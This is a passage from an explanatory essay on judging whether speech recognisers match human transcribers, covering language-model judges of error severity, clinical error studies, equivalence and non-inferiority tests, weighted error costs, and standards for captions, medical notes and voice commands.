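which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge's kappa was 0.78, compared with 0.53 for a rule that flagged any transcript with a word error rate above zero. That rule is a crude use of word error rate. If the rule instead flagged transcripts above the best possible cut-off, its kappa rose to 0.67, which is a fairer comparison.

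The average word error rate of six commercial services was 15.0% when callers were giving names, numbers and other inputs, lower than the 18.7% for the rest of the calls. But 28.6% of the utterances with these inputs had a significant error, compared with 17.0% of the others, because one wrong character makes a code useless.

### Consequences for a clinician

A reader's preference may not match the harm an error could do. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two eye doctors to judge 298 errors in transcripts of patients' speech. The recordings came from 21 real follow-up calls after cataract surgery and 21 mock consultations with family doctors. For each error, the doctors read the correct and machine versions with a few preceding lines of conversation. They then rated whether seeing only the machine version would have changed their understanding of the patient's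 clinical condition: 0 for no change, 1 for a change with minimal clinical impact and 2 for a change with significant clinical impact.

The two doctors gave the same label in 79% of cases, for a kappa of 0.54. Most of their disagreements were between labels 0 and 1. They then met to agree on a final label for each case, and Ellis and colleagues compared 28 automatic measures with these labels. The table shows Kendall's tau for a selection of the measures. Tau is 0 if a measure has no tendency to rank errors in the same order as the doctors, and it rises as the two orders agree more closely. The table omits the minus signs for measures on which a high score is good.

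| Measure | What it compares | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | sequences of up to four words | 0.13 |
| Word error rate | words | 0.21 |
| Character error rate | characters | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | embeddings of individual words in context | 0.23 |
| SBERT similarity | embeddings of whole sentences, as in SemDist | 0.32 |
| Clinical BLEURT | overall quality, after training on medical notes | 0.38 |
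| Entailment, smallest model | whether each version implies the other | 0.42 |

Word error rate was related to harm, averaging 15 percentage points higher for errors with significant impact than for harmless ones. The sample also makes every measure look somewhat worse than it would in ordinary use, because Ellis and colleagues left out perfect transcripts, which are always harmless and always score well.

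Two cases from the study show how the measures can fail. A doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient's answer began "Not throat", but the recogniser wrote "not so", so the transcript no longer ruled out a dangerous symptom. The word error rate was 11.8%, and the doctors rating the errors gave this one a 2. Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually", which became "it's sitting fine actually". This error was labelled 0, although the word error rate was 33.3%. The second transcript scored worse than the first on all 28 measures.

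Ellis and colleagues then built a judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 248 of the labelled cases to develop and refine its instructions. On the other 50, its label matched the final one 90% of the time (kappa 0.82), compared with 94% for one doctor's original labels and 80% for the other's. The judge is therefore about as reliable as one of these doctors, but with only 50 cases the 95% interval is wide, from 82% to 96%. The comparison with the other measures is also uneven, because none of them was developed using examples labelled by the same two doctors.

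### A general scale of consequences

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, try to measure consequences for any kind of speech. They first group neighbouring differences between the transcript and the reference into "gaps", so that one garbled phrase counts once. Each gap belongs to one of three tiers:

- Tier 0 changes only the wording, as in "set a alarm".
- Tier 1 changes what a reader understands but not the outcome. If someone asks for an early alarm because of a flight and the transcript has "fight", the alarm still rings on time.
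- Tier 2 changes the outcome, as in "cancel an alarm".

The worst gap sets the base score, β, which is 0, 1 or 2, with steps of a third for borderline cases. The other gaps can add less than a third of a point:

S = β + Q / 3

For a transcript with only tier 0 gaps, Q = 1 − ρˣ, where x is the number of gaps beyond the first and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. If higher tiers have gaps, the same step repeats from the lowest tier upwards, with the previous result added to x each time. Dividing S by 7/3 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

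If ρ is set to 0.5 as an illustration, ten harmless gaps have a Q of 0.998 and a final score of 0.14. A single tier 2 gap scores 0.86, and adding two harmless gaps raises the score only to 0.89. No number of harmless errors can outweigh a serious one, whereas word error rate always counts ten small errors as worse than one serious error.

Sorting gaps into tiers requires judgement, so Lu and colleagues had large language models label the training examples. They then trained a much smaller model, SITAR, on 12,347 pairs of texts to predict the score directly. SITAR runs without a language-model judge and always gives the same score for the same pair.

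SITAR's predictions follow the scale only roughly, and they are much better at separating harmless errors from the rest than at recognising the most serious ones. In a test with 330 constructed transcripts, those with a single tier 0 gap averaged 0.08, close to the intended 0. Those with a single tier 1 gap averaged 0.52 and those with a single tier 2 gap 0.66, where the formula gives 0.43 and 0.86. The middle half of the scores ran from 0.39 to 0.64 for tier 1 and from 0.57 to 0.76 for tier 2, so a score of 0.6 could come from either tier.

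When two transcripts of the same sentence differed in severity, SITAR's ranking matched the labels from two doctoral students 84% of the time. This figure may be too high because Lu and colleagues used model predictions both to choose 30 of 35 candidate sentences and to settle the students' disagreements.

SITAR can reverse a ranking by word error rate. On audiobooks, a small Whisper model had a word error rate of 4.0%, and wav2vec2-large, an older design, had 2.9%. But Whisper had the better SITAR score, 0.10 compared with 0.13. Lu and colleagues did not check with human readers which system's transcripts were more harmful.

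### Objections and replies

Li and Ray's judge missed 24% of the errors that people considered significant, and 14% of the errors it flagged were false alarms. Together, these mistakes make its count of significant errors about 11% too low. This would distort a comparison mainly if the undercount differed between transcribers. Microsoft's human transcribers left out more words than its machine but got fewer wrong, so a judge that detected wrong words more readily than missing ones would favour the humans.

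One argument for using a language model as the judge is that the alternatives are worse. The rule that flagged any difference in wording caught 95% of the significant errors, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Human judges also disagree, as the two eye doctors did. *Interactive ASR* (2026) reports that a language model's verdicts on 120 transcripts correlated at 0.83 with the average opinion of 28 people, while individual experts averaged 0.81.

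Which errors count as serious also depends on what the transcript is for. Li and Ray count a misspelled address as a significant error, while the clinical study's instructions class a changed address as harmless because it doesn't affect the patient's condition. The instructions make a large difference even with the same language model and recordings. When Li and Ray gave GPT-6 Astra the rules of an earlier measure, LASER, which penalises differences in filler words, its kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.56. Defenders of these measures can answer that counting all errors equally is also a choice, and one that suits few uses. But because seriousness depends on the use, a low rate of serious errors in banking calls is weak evidence of a low rate in medical ones.

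Results from these measures can be hard to reproduce, partly because "semantic distance" can refer to many different calculations. In *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) varied the language model and the way of combining its output into one embedding. Depending on these choices, the measure agreed with unanimous readers between 59% and 90% of the time. When a language model is used as a judge, a company can also change or withdraw the model after the scores are published.

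Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing and publishing every part of the procedure. Voice Code Bench uses one frozen version of an open model, with public data and scoring code. Li and Ray's judge runs on a commercial model, but only 0.3% of its verdicts changed when they repeated the scoring with different random seeds. Some of the recognisers varied far more. OpenAI's transcription service returned different text for 45% of recordings when Li and Ray sent them twice, although its utterance error rate barely changed. Cost is a smaller obstacle than it used to be, since rewriting and judging 1,000 transcripts cost Li and Ray about $9 at list prices.

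### Professional transcripts

None of these studies used its measure to score professional transcribers. The transcripts they scored came from machines or from researchers who edited texts to create particular errors. In mu-bench, professionals wrote the reference transcripts and a second group checked them. The test counts these transcripts as correct, so it cannot measure how often professionals mishear an account number.

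A human baseline for entity match would require other professionals to transcribe the same 300 recordings without seeing the reference. People may also struggle to transcribe an unfamiliar web address or file path by ear, so Whisper's 87% could be above or below the human level. Without a human score, no one can claim parity on exact values.

For conversational speech, a judge could rate the errors in the human and machine transcripts from Microsoft's 2016 experiment without any new transcription. Researchers would first need to test the judge against human ratings of both sets of errors, to check that it rates omissions and wrong words equally accurately.

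## When two transcribers count as equivalent

Even with a reliable way to judge each error, people can disagree about whether two transcribers are equivalent, because they may mean any of four things:

- Their totals are equal, so they have the same word error rate on a test set.
- Their totals are statistically equivalent, so the test contained enough speech to rule out any difference large enough to matter.
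- Their error profiles are equal, so their mistakes fall in the same proportions on the same kinds of word and speaker, with the same consequences.
- They are interchangeable for a given use, so someone could swap one for the other and the work that depends on the transcript would go just as well.

Suppose Ana and Ben each transcribe the same 1,000 words of calls to a plumbing supplier, and each makes 50 errors, for a word error rate of 5%. With so small a sample, their true error rates could plausibly differ by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, even if errors were independent of each other. They also make different kinds of errors. Ana leaves out words such as "uh-huh" and "the", while Ben mostly gets part numbers and quantities wrong. A manager who wants to know what callers complain about could use either transcript, but the warehouse could fill orders only from Ana's.

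One of the other claims can also be true when another is false. Error rates of 5.0% and 5.2% can be statistically equivalent without being equal. Transcribers with error rates of 2% and 10% can have the same profile. Two transcribers who differ in every other way are interchangeable if nobody needs the words they get wrong.

### Three tests on Microsoft's transcripts

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two transcribers were equally accurate. Researchers usually call the difference significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time. Stolcke and Droppo applied three such tests to Microsoft's human and machine transcripts.

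The matched-pairs test divides the conversations into short segments, cutting only at words that both transcribers got right, so that a run of connected errors stays together. For each segment, it subtracts the human errors from the machine errors, and then calculates

W = average difference / (σ / √n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of segments. A value of W above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant.

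The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks that favour the machine with those that favour the people. Large differences count for more than small ones, but a single extreme case can't dominate the result. The sign test counts how often each transcriber made fewer errors, regardless of the size of the difference, and compares that count with what coin tosses would produce.

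The three tests can give different results on the same data. Suppose the machine makes one error fewer than the person in each of 120 utterances and two more in each of 80. The sign test favours the machine, 120 to 80. The Wilcoxon test favours the person, because the person made fewer errors in all the utterances with the larger difference. The machine makes 40 more errors in total, but this difference falls just short of significance in the matched-pairs test.

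Stolcke and Droppo's tests showed no significant difference between the machine and the human transcriber. After Mansfield and colleagues' 2021 rescoring, only the sign test showed a significant difference, in the machine's favour. The machine apparently transcribed individual utterances better slightly more often than the human did, but it had no clear lead in total errors.

Even the sign test result may be less certain than it looks, because the test treats utterances as independent. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (Liu and Peng, 2019) points out that errors on the same speaker or topic tend to be correlated, so forty utterances by one person provide less information than forty by different people. In the paper's simulations with strongly correlated errors, standard 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only 41% of the time.

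Their remedy is to keep related utterances together. A program draws whole speakers or conversations at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original set. It recalculates the difference in error rate, repeats this many times and uses the spread of the results as the margin of uncertainty. On two real test sets, this made the confidence intervals about 1.5 and 2 times as wide. The standard errors were 0.12 and 0.15 percentage points, although these sets contained seven to nine times as many words as Switchboard.

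### Testing for equivalence

A test that finds no significant difference between two transcribers may have too little data to detect one. With only ten minutes of speech, almost any two competent transcribers would show no significant difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls interpreting such results as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

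An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, Δ, below which a difference would not matter. The test then tries to reject two hypotheses:

- the machine's error rate is higher than the human rate by at least Δ;
- the machine's error rate is lower than the human rate by at least Δ.

The totals are statistically equivalent if the data reject, at the 5% level, both the hypothesis that the difference is Δ or more and the hypothesis that it is −Δ or less. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. With a very large test, a difference can be both statistically significant and too small to matter.

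In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends setting the margin in advance, since a researcher who has seen the results can always find one that fits them. The margin should depend on how the transcripts will be used. Switchboard has about 10,000 words per hour of conversation, so a difference of 0.5 percentage points means 50 more errors an hour. If an editor needs ten seconds to fix each one, that adds about eight minutes of work per hour of conversation, which some publishers might not accept. Margins from other fields can be far too wide. Tomek and colleagues mention that two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the confidence interval for the ratio between them lies within the range 0.80 to 1.25. Around a human error rate of 5.9%, that range would run from 4.7% to 7.4%.

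Neither Microsoft nor its critics ran an equivalence test, but Stolcke and Droppo published enough figures for a rough one. On Switchboard, the average error rate per speaker was 6.1% for the machine and 6.2% for the people, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 3.4 and a correlation of 0.65. The standard deviation of the difference between them is therefore

√(2.8² + 3.4² − 2 × 0.65 × 2.8 × 3.4) ≈ 2.65

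Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of speakers, 40, gives a standard error of about 0.42 percentage points. The 90% confidence interval is therefore −0.8 to 0.6 points, so the totals are equivalent with a margin of one point but not half a point.

The same calculation for CallHome, without the two people who spoke only briefly, gives an interval from about −2.0 to 0.2. The machine could be two points better than the vendor's transcribers, so the totals do not count as equivalent with a margin of one point. The machine is very unlikely to be a full point worse.

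Microsoft announced a lead of 0.1 points on Switchboard. To show that two transcribers are equivalent within a margin that small, a test would need about 1,900 speakers instead of 40, even if the measured difference were exactly zero.

### Replacing people with a machine

A company that wants to replace its transcribers has no reason to object if the machine is better, so it needs only a non-inferiority test. This test drops the second hypothesis and checks only whether the machine is worse by more than the margin. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* gives the medical example of a simpler operation that surgeons expect to work about as well as the standard one.

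Researchers have adapted this approach to language models that label data in place of people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each human annotator and gives the model an allowance, ε, because human work costs more. The model can replace the annotators if it passes against at least half of them.

If we apply this rule loosely to IBM's results and ignore sampling error, the outcome depends heavily on the allowance. With no allowance, the recogniser fails on Switchboard because it beats only one of Appen's three checked transcripts. With an allowance of 0.5 points, it passes against all three. On CallHome, it would need an allowance of more than 2.7 points to pass against two.

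*AltRA-Test* (2026) instead tests whether a mixed panel of people and a language model agrees about as well as an all-human panel. About 100 labelled items are often enough. But the test can't detect mistakes that the model and the people both make, and passing it means little if the people agree poorly among themselves. Both limits would apply to transcripts. If a recogniser and a transcriber get the same name wrong in the same way, a measure of agreement counts the error in the recogniser's favour.

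### Giving each type of error a cost

Equivalent totals are useful only if the errors in them are about equally bad. Microsoft's CallHome results, which Xiong and colleagues broke down by type, show how quickly a tie can disappear when they are not. Per 100 words, the machine made 2.4 more substitutions and 0.7 more insertions than the people, but 3.2 fewer deletions. If s, d and i are the costs of one error of each type, then

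machine cost − human cost = 2.4s − 3.2d + 0.7i

A positive result means the human transcribers did better. The table shows the total penalty per 100 words, first with equal penalties and then with each penalty doubled in turn.

| Costs | Machine | People | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors cost 1 | 11.2 | 11.3 | almost level |
| Wrong words cost 2 | 17.7 | 15.4 | people |
| Missing words cost 2 | 14.5 | 17.8 | machine |
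| Extra words cost 2 | 12.6 | 12.0 | people |

The two transcribers score equally when 2.4s + 0.7i = 3.2d, where s, i and d are the weights for wrong, extra and missing words. If missing and extra words both have a weight of 1, the scores are equal at s = 2.5 / 2.4, or about 1.04. The people do better if a wrong word counts as more than about 4% worse than a missing one.

That figure is more precise than the data allow. The published rates are rounded to the nearest tenth, so the true break-even point could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.2. The gaps for doubled substitutions and deletions are 2.3 and 3.3, and rounding could change them by at most 0.4, so it can't reverse those results. But it could account for most of the smaller gap for doubled insertions.

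Weighting matters less when the total error rates are far apart. On CallHome, Appen's best transcriber had an error rate of 6.8% and Microsoft's machine had one of 11.0%. Whatever the mix of errors, the machine could have the lower weighted error rate only if some type of error counted at least 1.6 times as much as another (11.0 / 6.8).

The formula also assumes that errors of one type are equally serious on average, whether a person or a machine makes them. A machine that gets rare names wrong and a person who writes "a" for "the" both make substitutions, but the machine's errors would need a higher value of s.

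### Whether the errors need to be alike

Microsoft compared its system with ordinary professional transcription, while Saon and colleagues at IBM wanted to compare theirs with the best transcriber they could get. Both comparisons use total errors, so neither settles whether the machine's mistakes would cause the same trouble as a person's.

Stolcke and Droppo thought it was important whether machines make the same kinds of mistakes as people when the transcript is passed to other software, as in the live translation of Skype calls. If the mistakes were different, developers would have to find out how they affected the later steps and compensate for them. For instance, leaving "uh" out of a transcript does little harm to a translation, but replacing it with "uh-huh" may lead the other caller to think the speaker agrees.

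This is a good reason to test the whole system, but a recogniser's errors don't have to resemble a human's for the system to work well, because developers can adapt a translation program to the recogniser's typical mistakes. Nor is resemblance enough, since an omission that a human might also make can still ruin a sentence.

Different mistakes can even be useful. Microsoft's recogniser combined several models, chosen partly because they complemented each other. According to Stolcke and Droppo, the individual models had error rates of 6.4% to 7.7% on Switchboard, but together they reached 5.8%. If they had all made the same mistakes, combining them would not have lowered the error rate.

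The overlap between errors also matters when a person's transcript is used to check a machine's. Suppose each gets 500 words wrong in a 10,000-word recording. If their errors are independent, only about 25 fall on the same words, and a reviewer who listens again wherever the two versions differ will find nearly all the others. If the errors are identical, the versions never differ and the reviewer finds none. Real transcripts fall between these extremes because some speech is hard for everyone. The person also has to transcribe independently, because someone who corrects the machine's draft may overlook its mistakes.

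As Mansfield and colleagues argue, a dialogue system that works from text may need a better transcript than a person would write, because it can't respond to hesitations and backchannels that its recogniser leaves out. In Microsoft's experiment, the people were 3.5 times as likely as the machine to miss one of these sounds when it stood alone. But listeners still use these sounds. An "uh" can help them work out that the speaker is about to mention something new, or follow a sentence that the speaker restarts.

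A transcriber is the wrong standard for a conversational partner, since people notice more than they write down. That doesn't mean a system's total error rate must be lower than a transcriber's, because it could have the same total with fewer mistakes on conversational words and more elsewhere. Some newer language models also take audio as input, so they could respond to a hesitation without transcribing it.

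### Captions

Live captions show how little equal error totals can matter. Stenographers, who type in shorthand, and respeakers, who repeat the speech clearly to a recogniser, both shorten what people say to keep up. *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* reports a 2020 test by Romero-Fresco and Fresno in which stenographers' captions had 10.9% fewer words than the soundtrack, while automatic captions had only 2.1% fewer. The stenographers' word error rate against a full transcript must therefore have been at least 10.9%.

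Romero-Fresco and Fresno scored the captions with the NER model, a standard measure for live captioning:

accuracy = (N − E − R) / N × 100

N is the number of words in the captions, E is the total for editing errors, such as omissions that lose information, and R is the total for recognition errors. A minor error counts as 0.25, one that confuses viewers as 0.5 and one that misleads them as 1. Shortening a sentence without losing information does not count as an error. The stenographers averaged 99.1% and the automatic captions 96.3%, which is below the accepted minimum of 98%.

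Machines can also differ from each other in the kinds of errors they make. In a 2018 test, Google's captions had about 28 errors a minute and Microsoft's about 21, but only 20% of Google's errors were confusing or misleading, compared with 35% of Microsoft's. That is about 5.6 such errors a minute for Google and 7.4 for Microsoft, so Google's captions caused fewer comprehension problems despite having more errors overall.

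Automatic captions have improved since then. *Fit for What Purpose?* (Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen, 2025) reports how Lexi, AI-Media's automatic captioning system, did on a certification test designed for human captioners. Lexi averaged 98.56% in English and 98.26% in Spanish. A large British study of human captions from 2013 to 2015 found an average of 98.4%, though later samples mostly averaged between 98.9% and 99.4%.

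The 98% minimum originally came from tests with viewers, so passing it is evidence that captions are good enough to use. This is closer to showing interchangeability than a comparison of totals is. But the result depends on the programme. Lexi scored only 97.37% on a podcast with four internet celebrities, even before counting wrongly identified speakers. The test also used just ten English clips, too few to establish statistical equivalence with human captioners. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen suggest using automatic captions to cover large amounts of material and human captions where viewers need more careful work.

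In the United States, the question has legal consequences for captioned telephone calls, because disability law entitles people with hearing loss to a "functionally equivalent" service. The Federal Communications Commission's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) allowed ClearCaptions to provide fully automatic captions on condition that its performance with real users was then verified. The Clear2Connect Coalition of 27 disability and veterans' groups has opposed such approvals. Speech Technology Magazine's *Clear2Connect Coalition Strongly Opposes FCC Decision on Captioning with Automatic Speech Recognition* reports the coalition's objection that the supporting study was small and used different methods for different technologies. If so, the study could not have shown equivalence, even if its averages were close.

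### Medical notes

A single word can change the meaning of a medical note. Two transcribers could make the same number of errors, and even omit the same number of words, while one drops "the" and the other drops "not" from "not allergic to penicillin". It is more useful to compare how often they make errors that would change a clinician's understanding, which Ellis and colleagues try to capture with their clinical labels.

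Serious errors are rare in good transcripts, so a test needs many notes. If reviewers find none in n independent notes, the true rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

with 95% confidence. Fifty flawless notes are compatible with a serious error in 6% of notes. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a hospital would need about 3,000 notes without a serious error. It would need similar evidence about its human transcribers before it could say that the machine was no worse.

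The hospital also has to test the process it will use. If a doctor reads and signs each note, a machine that leaves obvious gaps may be safer than one that makes fewer mistakes but writes a plausible wrong dose, because the doctor is more likely to notice a gap. If the notes go straight into the patient's record, the gap may stay there.

### Voice commands

A voice command only has to make the device do what the speaker wanted. "Set a alarm for seven" and "set alarm for 7" both set the alarm, so recognisers with very different word error rates may be interchangeable. The natural test compares the resulting actions, and two recognisers differ only on commands where one succeeds and the other fails. If, out of 1,000 commands, each fails on 40 that the other gets right, their total failures are equal. But if one fails on song titles and the other on "lock the front door", a household would have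 good reason to prefer the first.

Human transcribers are too slow to be a good standard for voice commands, however accurate they are. Appen's transcribers took 12 to 14 times the length of the recording for a first pass. At that rate, a three-second command would take about 40 seconds to transcribe, and the person who gave it would probably have done the task themselves by then.
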